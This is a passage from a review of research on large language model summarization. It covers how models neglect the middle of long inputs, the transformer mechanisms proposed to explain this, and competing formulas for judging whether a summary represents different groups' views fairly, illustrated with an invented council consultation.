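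Their main evidence on middle documents comes from 157 Multi-News sets of one to nine articles each. The table compares where in the input the content of the models' summaries and the reference summaries came from, on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end).

| Model | Median position, model | Median position, references | Largest gap | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.453 | 0.459 | 0.022 | No |
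| Phi-3-mini | 0.455 | 0.466 | 0.028 | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.436 | 0.464 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 0.381 | 0.537 | 0.216 | Yes |

Rahimi and colleagues cite the medians near 0.5 as evidence that models use the middle. But a U-shaped pattern can also produce a median or average position near 0.5.

The "largest gap" column is better evidence. It comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares running totals, as the Wasserstein distance does, but takes only the largest difference between them. In the previous section's five-bin example, the largest gap between the U-shaped pattern and even use was 0.2. Four of the five models have gaps below 0.03, so they cannot have neglected the middle much more than the people who wrote the references. The differences for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant but tiny.

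Mistral has a much larger gap than the other models, and its summaries clearly favor earlier content. Its references also have a different median from those for the other models, which suggests that it was tested on a different set of examples.

The close matches with the human references don't rule out neglect of the middle, because the people who wrote the references may have neglected it too. The prompt also asked the models to summarize each article, so the test doesn't show whether they would cover the middle ones without that instruction.

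Results for long documents were mixed. For government reports averaging about 11,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 and Llama did not differ significantly from the references, and the largest gap for any model was 0.077. For arXiv papers of about 9,000 tokens, the gaps were 0.123 for GPT-3.5 and 0.119 for Mistral. Mistral took 38 percent of its content from the first of five sections, while the references took 27 percent. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the arXiv results come from "systematic under-selection of middle sections".

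The researchers interpret the contrast between papers and reports as evidence that models adapt to the type of document. This explains why a model's pattern differs between collections, but it doesn't justify the pattern on arXiv. The researchers use human reference summaries to judge where the important content lies, and on arXiv three of the five models differed significantly from those references. Phi-3 and Qwen did not, so even there, not every model neglected the middle.

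The models were also small or old. Four had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-3.5, from 2023. The evidence for middle neglect has the same limitation, since Ravaut and colleagues tested models of the same generation or older.

### Conversations, videos and newer models

Sun and colleagues introduce PoSum-Bench by claiming that models often overemphasize the beginning or end of a conversation and neglect the middle. The benchmark covers meetings, casual conversations and customer service in English and French, but it cannot test this claim because its score does not detect neglect of the middle.

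*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* provides a more recent test, with two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and seven smaller open models. Each model watched four short videos and wrote a separate summary of each. The researchers rotated the order so that every video appeared once in each position. They then measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered:

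Middle-edge gap = average coverage of the second and third videos − average coverage of the first and fourth

For example, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B covered 43.9 percent of the descriptions for household videos in first position, 41.2 percent in second, 40.5 percent in third and 42.9 percent in fourth. The gap is −2.6 points, so the model left out slightly more detail from the middle videos. The table summarizes the published gaps for six combinations of topic and video length.

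| Models | Combinations with lower coverage in the middle | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 33 of 42 | −1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 6 | +0.2 points |

The open models usually covered the middle slightly less, while the two stronger models showed no consistent pattern. Each combination used only 27 groups of four videos, so a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The 33 negative gaps are harder to attribute to chance, though they are not independent, because all the models were given the same videos.

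Stronger models can still be sensitive to input order. For pairs of short household videos, the researchers scored each model's preference on a scale from −100 (only the first video) to 100 (only the second). GPT-5.4 scored −15 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18. GPT-5.4's summaries of the second video tended to be more generic. One mentioned a pit stop and loose tires but not that someone was changing the tires. On the other pairs, both models scored between −2 and 7, so these two results may be unusual.

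In one test with household videos, the middle-edge gap widened as the summaries got longer, from −0.6 points with two sentences per video to −2.6 with four and −3.7 with six. Very short summaries left out so much about every video that position made little difference. The details added in longer summaries were disproportionately about the first and last videos.

Text summaries may behave differently. The videos lasted at most two minutes, and the model had to write something about each one, so the test could detect only lost detail. In an ordinary summary of several documents, a model can leave out a middle document altogether.

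In the question-answering study by Li and colleagues, position made little difference to the strongest models' accuracy in English, although most models still had a U-shaped curve, with lower accuracy in the middle than at either end. Turning on the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 or DeepSeek-V4, in which the model reasons at length before answering, made accuracy more even across positions.

Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about two thirds of them, thinking helped the model compare conflicting documents or identify the most relevant one. A model needs both abilities to summarize several documents, so reasoning may reduce neglect of the middle in summaries too, but they did not test this.

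### Which findings conflict

The studies conflict most clearly on short news articles. Ravaut and colleagues found that models rely on the opening more than human references do, while Rahimi and colleagues found that they rely on it less. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so the findings cannot both be right. The cross-encoder agrees better with human annotators on these collections, which favours Rahimi and colleagues. But this dispute is about the openings of articles that average less than 1,000 tokens, so resolving it wouldn't settle what happens to the middle of a long report.

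Studies of scientific-paper summaries agree more in their results than their conclusions suggest. Ravaut and colleagues matched texts by shared words and Rahimi and colleagues by meaning, and both found that several models drew too heavily on the beginning and end. The two methods are prone to different errors, so measurement error is unlikely to explain this. Wan and colleagues also found that models made more errors about the middle sections. That would fit either side of the dispute, because a model can give the middle a fair share of the summary and still misreport it.

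The results on Multi-News are also compatible, because the prompts differed. Ravaut and colleagues asked for one summary of a fixed number of sentences, while Rahimi and colleagues asked for a summary of each article. Models may neglect the middle articles when writing a single summary but cover them when asked to summarize each one. The general conclusions do conflict, since models cannot both largely ignore the middle and use it about as much as people do. Neither conclusion holds for all the models and documents in these studies.

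The small gaps for recent models don't contradict the large ones from 2023, because models may have improved. They probably have at question answering, since Li and colleagues closely followed the design of the earlier experiment, though with different questions. Whether they have improved at summaries is uncertain, because none of these studies tests a 2026 model on ordinary summaries of long texts. Such a test could place equally important facts throughout a text of 100,000 words, move them between runs and ask for a summary of fixed length without naming any part of the source. If the model leaves out the middle, facts that appear in its summaries when placed elsewhere should disappear when moved there.

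## Why position affects what a model uses

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token and revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of the content of the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the tokens match. The model predicts the next token from the last position in the final layer, so a passage in the source can affect the summary only if its content reaches that position.

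### Causal masking favours the beginning

A causal mask stops each token from attending to the tokens after it. Training requires this because the model learns by predicting the next token, which would otherwise be available as input. With this mask, the first token can pass content to every other token, while the last can pass it only to itself.

The advantage grows with each layer. In an input of four tokens, the fourth draws on the first both directly and through the second and third, which already contain content from the first. The table shows how much each token contributes to the fourth if every token attends equally to all the tokens available to it.

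| Layers | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Three, with residual connections | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

The last row adds residual connections, which real transformers have. They combine a token's existing content with the output of attention, here in equal parts. The fourth token now keeps much more of its own content, and the shares form a U shape.

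Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift towards the first token occurs even when attention is unequal. Their theorem covers networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections, whose weights stay within fixed limits. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100 percent, whatever the text is about. The proof relies on the fact that softmax, the function that turns matching scores into attention weights, never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Letting each token see only a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

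Researchers tested for position bias in small networks. Each network read eight items, each followed by a label, and then had to label a further item by finding its match among the eight. In training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. The researchers then tested the networks with identical items in two positions, comparing accuracy when the earlier one had the correct label with accuracy when the later one did. The networks favoured the earlier position, and those with more layers favoured it more strongly.

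The theorem explains why models favour the beginning of their input, but it predicts that the end will have almost no influence. It therefore doesn't fully support the claim, reported by MIT News in *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, that the team had discovered the mechanism behind middle neglect.

### Two explanations for the end

Attention matches tokens by their content, so designers add position encodings to represent word order. ALiBi, one such encoding, lowers the matching score of two tokens by a fixed amount m for each token of distance between them. At distance x, this multiplies the attention weight by e^(−mx), so nearby tokens get more attention. RoPE, another encoding, rotates each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. Wu and colleagues showed that RoPE also weakens attention with distance, though much more gently, if the model relies on the numbers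 that rotate slowly.

More layers counteract this decay. For ALiBi with a causal mask, Wu and colleagues found that the influence of a token x places back after t layers is, up to a constant factor:

Influence ∝ [(t + x)! ÷ (t! × x!)] × e^(−mx)

The formula peaks at roughly x = t ÷ (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the input, and more layers move it towards the beginning. But the formula has only a single peak, so it does not produce a U shape.

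Residual connections are the other explanation, and Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that they and the causal mask are enough to produce the U shape before any training. In an untrained model, attention is roughly equal, as in the table. For a long input and H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at position x, from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end), is:

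Influence = [ln(1/x)]^(H−1) ÷ (H − 1)!

If every position had equal influence, the value would be 1 everywhere. With three layers, the formula gives 10.6 near the start of the input (x = 0.01), 0.24 in the middle (x = 0.5) and 0.006 near the end (x = 0.9). Residual connections increase the influence of tokens in the middle and add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury checked this on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how much a small change to each input token altered the final state. The ranking of positions by this measure matched the theory's prediction almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99). Removing RoPE made almost no difference, which rules it out as the cause in an untrained model, since rotating random numbers leaves them just as random. The test doesn't show what RoPE does in a trained model.

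The spike also covers only one token, whereas the summaries in the previous section favoured the whole last tenth of the input. In the trained version of the same model, the raised influence extended over the final 10 to 15 percent of tokens. A preference for the closing passage therefore seems to require training. The dip in the middle remained after training, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

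### A theory that combines the forces

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, a paper first posted in February 2026, describe each layer as a mixture:

R = (1 − λ) × I + λ × A

Here A contains the attention weights, I stands for a token keeping its own content, and λ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying R across all layers gives each token's total influence on the last position. The main assumption is that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions than earlier tokens do. Checks on real models found violations in at most 0.42 percent of comparisons.

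Under this assumption, they proved that each additional layer moves influence towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections (a lower λ) and encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. They did not prove that the result must be a U shape; that depends on the strength of each effect.

Under the revised theorem about the first token, later tokens keep some influence if the λ values of infinitely many layers add up to a finite number. If the sum is infinite, as it is when λ is the same in every layer, the first token still takes over. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't establish which case describes them.

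The tests used ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For inputs of 256 tokens, the researchers compared each position's predicted influence with how strongly a small change there affected the next token's probability. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average Wasserstein distance between the two patterns was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a version without residual connections. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention's contribution in six models, influence moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

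Chowdhury objects that the theory is partly circular as an account of architecture, because Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in trained models. The objection is fair when it comes to where the bias originates, but it matters less for the predictions, because the researchers estimated λ without using the influence patterns they were predicting. The evidence is strongest for models with ALiBi, where they removed all information about the text's content from the attention weights and still predicted the pattern well.

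In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) had four models predict the next word from ten words of context and measured how much each position mattered in each layer. The last positions mattered more in later layers, and the advantage of the first positions was small and mostly faded. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that additional layers favour the beginning, because by a late layer the last position already contains content from earlier words, and measuring that position doesn't show which words the content came from. The patterns were almost identical for ordinary and scrambled text, which is good evidence that they don't depend on meaning.

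### What training rewards

Training can teach a model where to look. In news text, for example, the inverted pyramid rewards a model for favouring the opening.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of training data. Two-layer networks with position encodings developed a U-shaped accuracy curve when the matching item was always first or last in training, but not when it could be anywhere. This complicates the claim that architecture alone produces the U shape, although Chowdhury measured influence rather than accuracy and doesn't equate the two.

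Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, instead attribute the U shape to the mixture of tasks a model has to learn. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, and in another, only the last one to seven words.

Models trained to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly but tended to start at the beginning. Models trained to repeat the last few words favoured the end. When trained on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything but now started from either end.

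The tendency to start at the beginning also appeared in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order without a transformer's causal mask. It did not appear in T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to tokens on both sides. So reading in one direction seems to matter more than how the model does so, though T5 also differs from the other models in other ways.

The order of recall could matter more for summaries than for lists. A model that starts at the beginning of a 64-word list omits nothing if it can repeat all the words, but a summary with room for five points might be full before the model gets to the later material. Salvatore and colleagues did not test this.

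### Attention sinks

The first few tokens of an input, which researchers call attention sinks, often receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no other token is relevant to the current one, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available.

Wu and colleagues connect attention sinks to the mask, which limits the tokens each token can see. The first token is the only one whose content can reach every other token, directly or through intermediate tokens. Earlier experiments they cite fit this explanation. When each token could see only a window of recent ones, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text. When every token could see a fixed group at the start, all the tokens in that group became sinks.

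Salvatore and colleagues tested whether sinks affect recall by disrupting the attention layers that contained them. Models that had to repeat the whole list got worse throughout, especially at the first word, while recall of the last few words did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses. The sinks therefore seem to help these models recall a whole sequence, including its beginning.

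This is still weak evidence that attention sinks make a model favour an opening paragraph. The first token is often just a start-of-text marker or part of an instruction, so attention to it doesn't give the model any content from the first page of a report.

### How full the context window is

Studies of middle neglect used inputs of very different lengths, which may explain some of their disagreements. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured length as a share of each model's context window instead of in tokens. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, including three versions of Llama 3 70B.

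The researchers put a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, which filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window. They asked two questions about each passage. One required the model to find a stated fact, and the other to combine several facts. They then calculated:

Middle neglect = (accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle) + (accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle)

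The score is zero unless accuracy is higher at both the beginning and the end of the input than in the middle. It was highest when the input filled about 38 percent of the context window for tasks that involved finding facts, and 25 percent for tasks that involved combining them. The score fell sharply once the input filled more than half the window, because accuracy at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below. Accuracy at the end held up, so the models did better the closer the relevant passage was to the end.

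The change came at a similar share of the context window across models, so distance in tokens can't easily explain it. An input of 4,000 tokens fills half of an 8,000-token window but only 3 percent of a 128,000-token one. Veseli and colleagues suspect that training data contains more short texts than long ones, or that position is a better guide to importance in short texts, but they did not test either idea.

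Almost every source fills less than half of a million-token window, which would be the range where middle neglect is strongest. But a 16,000-token report fills only 1.6 percent of such a window, well below the smallest share in these tests.

### Larger models share the design but not the bias

Larger models' accuracy tends to depend less on position, although they usually have more layers and should do worse if architecture determined position bias. In English multiple-choice tests, Li and colleagues placed the correct answer at each option from A to D. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B and 3.8 for Qwen3-32B. The letters always appeared in alphabetical order, so some of this gap may reflect a preference for a letter rather than a position.

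The prompt mattered too. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step, without examples, reduced its gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points with no change to its architecture or training. The architecture may bias every model towards certain positions, but a capable model can evidently compensate for much of that bias in tasks with a clear question.

### From retrieval to summaries

None of these experiments measured what a model leaves out of a summary. Wu et al. and Veseli et al. tested whether models could find or use particular information, and Salvatore et al. tested recall of lists. Herasimchyk et al. and Chowdhury measured influence on the model's final state or next token. Herasimchyk et al. leave even the connection between influence and retrieval to future work.

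The theories apply to summaries at a basic level, because the same attention layers process the source. But the last position moves as the model writes. After the first sentence, the most recent tokens are the summary's own words, and many prompts also put an instruction between the source and the summary. A bias toward recent tokens may therefore help the model continue its sentence without much favoring the end of the source.

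Summarizing also requires judging what is important. A model that has learned that important points come first may omit a fact from the middle of a document, even if it can report that fact when asked. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately emphasize early positions for summarization. That might work for news, but it would be a poor choice for a report whose conclusions come last. Architecture alone also can't explain the previous section's finding that GPT-3.5 differed from human summaries in its use of scientific papers but not of government reports.

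Researchers could separate these explanations by extending the test suggested at the end of the previous section, which moves equally important facts to different positions in a long source. They would also ask the model a direct question about each fact, then repeat the summaries and questions after changing one suspected cause, such as the position encoding, the strength of attention or the order of information in the training data.

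If a model omits facts in the middle of a document from its summary and can't answer questions about them, it probably has trouble retrieving them. If it can answer the questions, the bias is in how it selects content. Veseli and colleagues made a similar comparison for reasoning. When models had found the relevant fact, their accuracy at combining facts varied much less with position, so most of the bias came from retrieval.

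Researchers could test whether a suspected cause affects summaries by changing it and counting the facts the summaries leave out. Some studies have done parts of this. Herasimchyk and colleagues altered the strength of attention, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention sinks, and several of the summary studies moved documents. None of these studies both changed a suspected cause and counted the missing facts.

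## What would count as a fair summary of many views

A summary of many people's opinions can be accurate and still give some groups far more space than others. Whether that is unfair depends on how much space each group should get, and researchers have proposed several conflicting rules for deciding this.

An invented example shows how they differ. A council receives 100 equally long responses to a consultation about a plan. Of these, 80 support the plan, 15 object to its cost and 5 report a safety hazard. The summary has room for five sentences of equal length, each about one group's view. Below, "4-1-0" means four sentences on support, one on cost and none on the hazard.

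### Equal and proportional shares

Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, defined two notions of fairness for extractive summaries of tweets. Suppose the source has N texts from K groups, with n texts from a given group, and the summary has S items, s of them from that group. The two notions are:

Equal representation: s ÷ S = 1 ÷ K for every group

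Proportional representation: s ÷ S = n ÷ N for every group

In the example, equal representation gives each of the three groups 1.67 of the summary's 5 sentences. Proportional representation gives 4 sentences to support, 0.75 to cost and 0.25 to the hazard. Rounding to whole sentences leaves 4 for support, 1 for cost and none for the hazard. An exactly proportional summary would need 20 sentences, with 16 on support, 3 on cost and 1 on the hazard.

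Dash and colleagues argue that fairness matters because the tweets in a summary get much more exposure than the rest. If groups of users write equally good tweets but hold different opinions, each group has a claim to some of that exposure. They checked both conditions on tweets about an allergy drug, the 2016 US presidential election and the #MeToo movement. They estimated quality by counting informative words and measuring overlap with human-written summaries, and found little difference between groups. Annotators reported that the groups mostly expressed different opinions. For example, women mentioned serious side effects of the drug, such as heart palpitations, that men did not.

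The case for equal representation is that groups whose tweets are equally good deserve equal treatment. One argument for proportional representation is that equal shares may be impossible when groups differ greatly in size. Another is that proportional shares make a tweet's chance of selection independent of who wrote it. Dash and colleagues don't prefer either notion, because different applications may need different ones.

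Proportional representation can leave out small groups, such as the respondents who raised the hazard. Equal representation gives that 5 percent of respondents a third of the summary, so each of them has 16 times the weight of a supporter. That may be right if the hazard is real, but five people with a baseless theory about the plan would get the same space. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of AI answers to political questions, defends similarly favouring the smaller side on the grounds that minorities often have less social power, but concedes that treating the sides equally is not always right.

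Dash and colleagues also use a looser version of proportional representation, based on a US rule for detecting discrimination in hiring. A group's selection rate is s ÷ n, and every group's rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. With 4-1-0, the rates are 5 percent for support, 6.7 percent for cost and 0 for the hazard. The hazard group fails, and so do the supporters, even though they have four of the five sentences. Rounding the cost group up to a whole sentence raised its rate to 6.7 percent, and 80 percent of that is 5.3. The shortest summary that passes has 17 sentences (13-3-1).

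### A minimum share for every group

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a fair summary as one that does not underrepresent any group. Abstractive summaries don't copy whole texts, so the paper estimates each group's share of a summary by comparing the summary's words or meaning with what each group wrote. The same word can count for several groups, for example if men and women both call a product "good".

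They describe two possible targets. Under ratio fairness, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the source, while under equal fairness all groups should have the same share. Users can also set their own target. Zhang and colleagues use ratio fairness in their tests because a summary should compress the source but keep its distribution of views, though they do not claim that this notion is more important. Their test is:

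A group is underrepresented if its share of the summary < τ × its share of the source

Here τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, which they normally set at 0.8. In the example, the minimum shares are 64 percent for support, 12 percent for cost and 4 percent for the hazard. A 4-1-0 summary fails because it omits the hazard, and a 3-1-1 summary fails because support gets only 60 percent. With a sixth sentence, a 4-1-1 summary passes. A five-sentence summary could also pass if one sentence briefly mentioned the hazard, because the hazard needs only four words in every hundred.

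This test gives a yes-or-no answer, and the share of summaries that fail it is called the Binary Unfair Rate. A second score measures the size of the shortfalls:

Unfair Error Rate = (1/K) × sum over groups of max(0, share of source − share of summary)

For 4-1-0, the only shortfall is the hazard's 0.05, so the rate is 0.05/3, or 0.017. For 3-1-1, support falls short by 0.20, so the rate is 0.20/3, or 0.067. The summary that omits the hazard therefore scores better, with a quarter of the rate of the one that includes it. A group that makes up 5 percent of the source can fall short by at most 5 points, so omitting a small group entirely has little effect on this score.

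Zhang and colleagues recommend a tolerance, τ, of at least 0.8 for political opinions and a lower one for everyday uses such as product reviews. If each group only has to appear in the summary, they suggest setting τ to 0. But every summary would then pass, because no share can be less than zero. A very small positive value would do what they intend.

### Equal Coverage

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that proportional representation ignores repetition. If many hotel guests praise the view, one sentence can cover all of them, and giving them more sentences would only repeat the point. A model can also write "most guests", so the number of sentences doesn't show how many people they cover. Li and colleagues therefore measure how far the summary covers each group's texts:

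1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple statements with one fact each, and software removes statements that mean nearly the same.
2. An entailment model estimates the probability that each text in the source implies each statement.
3. The average of these probabilities over a group's texts and all the statements is the group's coverage. The average over all texts is the overall coverage.

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × sum over groups of |overall coverage − the group's coverage|

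A score of 0 is the fairest. Suppose that all 80 supporters make the same four points, all 15 objectors make the same point about cost, and all five remaining respondents describe the same hazard. The 4-1-0 summary contains the supporters' four points and the objection to the cost. Each supporter's response implies four of the five sentences, so the supporters' coverage is 0.8. The coverage is 0.2 for the cost group and 0 for the hazard group, which gives:

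Overall coverage = (80 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2 + 5 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.67

Equal Coverage = (0.13 + 0.47 + 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.42

The supporters' four points have to be different. If the summary made one point in four ways, the first step would merge those sentences, leaving one statement on support and one on cost, and the score would be 0.175.

Now suppose instead that each of the 80 supporters gives a different reason, and the summary reports four of these reasons. Each of the four sentences now covers one supporter. Those four people have a coverage of 0.2 and the other 76 have 0, so the supporters' average is 0.01. The cost group still has 0.2 and the hazard group 0, and the overall coverage falls to 0.038:

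Equal Coverage = (0.028 + 0.162 + 0.038) ÷ 3 = 0.076

The summary still divides its sentences 4-1-0, but it now seems much fairer. Supporters count as underrepresented even though they have four of the five sentences. This makes some sense, because the summary leaves out the reasons of 76 supporters but covers everyone who objected to the cost. But the score improves mostly because the summary covers so few people. A summary of five sentences that no response implies would have a coverage of 0 for every group, and so get a perfect score. Equal Coverage is informative only alongside scores for faithfulness and completeness.

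The measure matches each of the older notions in one extreme case, and real consultations fall between the two. When all the members of each group say the same things, a group's coverage equals its share of the summary's sentences, so a perfect score requires equal representation. When no two responses say the same thing, coverage depends on the share of each group's responses that the summary uses, so a perfect score requires proportional representation.

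### Coverage Parity across many summaries

Averaging the Equal Coverage scores of many summaries can hide a systematic bias. One system might favor negative reviews in every summary, while another favors negative reviews in half and positive reviews in the other half. Their average scores could be the same, although only the first system consistently neglects one group. Li and colleagues designed Coverage Parity to tell them apart. For each text, they subtract the overall coverage in its own set from the text's coverage:

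Coverage Parity = (1/K) × sum over groups of |average difference for all the group's texts in the corpus|

For Coverage Parity, the software averages the differences across summaries before dropping their signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the first version of the example, the differences are +0.13 for support, −0.47 for cost and −0.67 for the hazard. Suppose a second consultation has groups of the same sizes, the members of each group again all make the same points, and the summary is divided 0-2-3. The differences are then −0.09, +0.31 and +0.51. Equal Coverage averages 0.36 over the two summaries, but Coverage Parity is only 0.06.

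If both summaries were divided 4-1-0, Coverage Parity would be 0.42, the same as Equal Coverage. Coverage Parity therefore measures systematic omission, and the sign of each average shows which group is underrepresented. But a good score doesn't protect anyone in a particular consultation. People who reported a hazard in the first consultation gain nothing from the extra space that a different group received in the second.

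Coverage Parity also depends on the mix of sources. Li and colleagues found that models tended to overrepresent the most common sentiment in a product's reviews. A corpus of mostly popular products could therefore make a model look biased towards praise, so Li and colleagues used equal numbers of review sets dominated by each sentiment.

The choice of entailment model can also affect fairness rankings. Li and colleagues ranked language models by fairness using three different entailment models, and the rankings were similar on most collections. But on political tweets, the Coverage Parity rankings from two of the entailment models had a correlation of −0.13. Li and colleagues could not check which entailment model was more accurate on tweets or reviews because they knew of no suitable test data.

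### Why one summary cannot satisfy every rule

Equal representation gives every group the same share of the summary, while proportional representation gives each group a share that matches its size. A summary can do both only if the groups are the same size, so no summary of groups of 80, 15 and 5 can do both, however long it is.

The table compares four ways to divide the five sentences. Huang and colleagues measure equal fairness by the equality gap, which is the difference between the largest and smallest shares of the summary. The third column of scores covers the case where all members of each group make the same points. The last column covers the case where every supporter gives a different reason, while members of each other group still make the same points. Lower scores are fairer in every column.

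| Sentences on support, cost and hazard | Unfair Error Rate | Equality gap | Equal Coverage, supporters agree | Equal Coverage, supporters differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 4-1-0 | 0.017 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.076 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.067 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.116 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.174 |

The 4-1-0 summary, which omits the hazard, scores best on the Unfair Error Rate. The 2-2-1 summary scores best on the equality gap, and also on Equal Coverage if the supporters agree. If the supporters all give different reasons, the Equal Coverage ranking reverses and 5-0-0, which leaves out both objections, scores best. An objection that many people share raises its group's coverage far above the supporters', so including it makes coverage less equal between the groups.

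The measures also give different results on real summaries. Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage scores with proportional representation scores for four models on five collections, and 19 of the 20 correlations were between −0.18 and 0.18. The fairest model overall was Gemma2-27b under Equal Coverage and GPT-3.5 under proportional representation. Huang and colleagues scored their news summaries on equal fairness, ratio fairness and three other measures, and no model family did well on all five. Some of that conflict may come from how they measured the two kinds of fairness. For equal fairness, they used a classifier to label each sentence as left, right or center, while for ratio fairness they used its confidence scores for the whole summary.

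Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, found that the rule used to judge fairness can determine which method does better. They compared two ways of choosing reviews for a model to summarize, one that matches the overall distribution of opinions and one that picks as varied a set as possible. Five language models judged the summaries. The first method did better by 8 percentage points at reflecting how common each view was, but the two were about equal at including all the viewpoints.

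These rules conflict partly because most of them measure fairness by how much space each view gets. A three-sentence summary could report, in one sentence each, that 80 people supported the plan, 15 objected to the cost and 5 described a hazard. It would fail a test of proportional representation because each group gets a third of the text, even though it tells the reader exactly how large each group is.

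### What the formulas leave out

All these measures need someone to sort the texts into groups, which may be difficult. Dash and colleagues collected 3,982 distinct tweets about #MeToo but kept only the 488 that all three annotators were certain a man or a woman had written. (The others included tweets from organizations, as well as tweets whose authors' gender was unclear.)

The choice of groups can also hide an omission. If the council sorts the responses only into "for" and "against", they split 80 to 20. The 4-1-0 summary is then proportional, even though it doesn't mention the hazard. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), early research on fairness mainly used demographic groups, while some recent work looks at how well summaries cover opinions. Checking coverage of opinions would reveal this omission only if the list of opinions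 included the hazard.

Proportional shares also depend on whether researchers count duplicate texts. Dash and colleagues removed exact duplicates because they saw no use for them in a summary. If 60 of the 80 supporters had sent the same form letter, removing duplicates would leave 21 supporting responses out of 41, and the supporters' proportional share would fall from 80 to 51 percent. Keeping the duplicates counts every person but gives organized campaigns more weight.

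Voting theory offers ways to represent people without fixing the groups in advance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes justified representation, which identifies the sides of an issue from how opinions are distributed. If n people share k places, it guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. For a five-sentence summary of 100 responses, the threshold is 20 people, so neither the cost group nor the hazard group is guaranteed a place. A group of five would need a summary of 20 sentences.

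*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies voting theory to check a finished summary. In one version, called Equal Split, each statement in the summary counts as 1, divided equally among the people it represents. In the 4-1-0 summary, each supporter's share is 4/80, or 0.05, and each cost objector's is 1/15, or 0.067. The five people who reported the hazard each have a share of 0. An even distribution would give everyone 5/100, or 0.05, so the calculation identifies these five individually as falling below it. For a real summary that seemed unbalanced, 35 contributors fell below the even share of about 0.13. This method doesn't require sorting people into groups, but someone still has to decide whom each statement represents.

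None of the formulas has a term for whether a point is true or important. If the report of a hazard is correct, the council may need to know about it more than anything else, even if only one person noticed it. If it is false, giving it a full sentence could alarm people for no reason. A fairness score treats both cases the same. Dash and colleagues' measure of textual quality doesn't help, because a false report can contain as many informative words as a true one.

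The formulas also treat groups as separate categories, although many opinions form a scale. Thakur and colleagues therefore sort reviews into seven steps from strongly negative to strongly positive and use the Wasserstein distance to compare the selected reviews with the whole collection. Replacing strong praise with strong criticism counts as an error six times as large as a shift of one step. They also warn that reviewers are not typical of all customers, so matching their proportions can give a summary "false authority". Likewise, a view expressed in 80 percent of consultation responses may not be held by 80 percent of residents.

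### Which measure fits people's judgment?

Li and colleagues tested whether people's judgments agree more with Equal Coverage or with proportional representation. They used GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews, because each set had only eight short reviews and most people can tell praise from criticism. They kept only sets with no neutral reviews and chose 25 summaries on which the two measures disagreed. Three online workers rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive.

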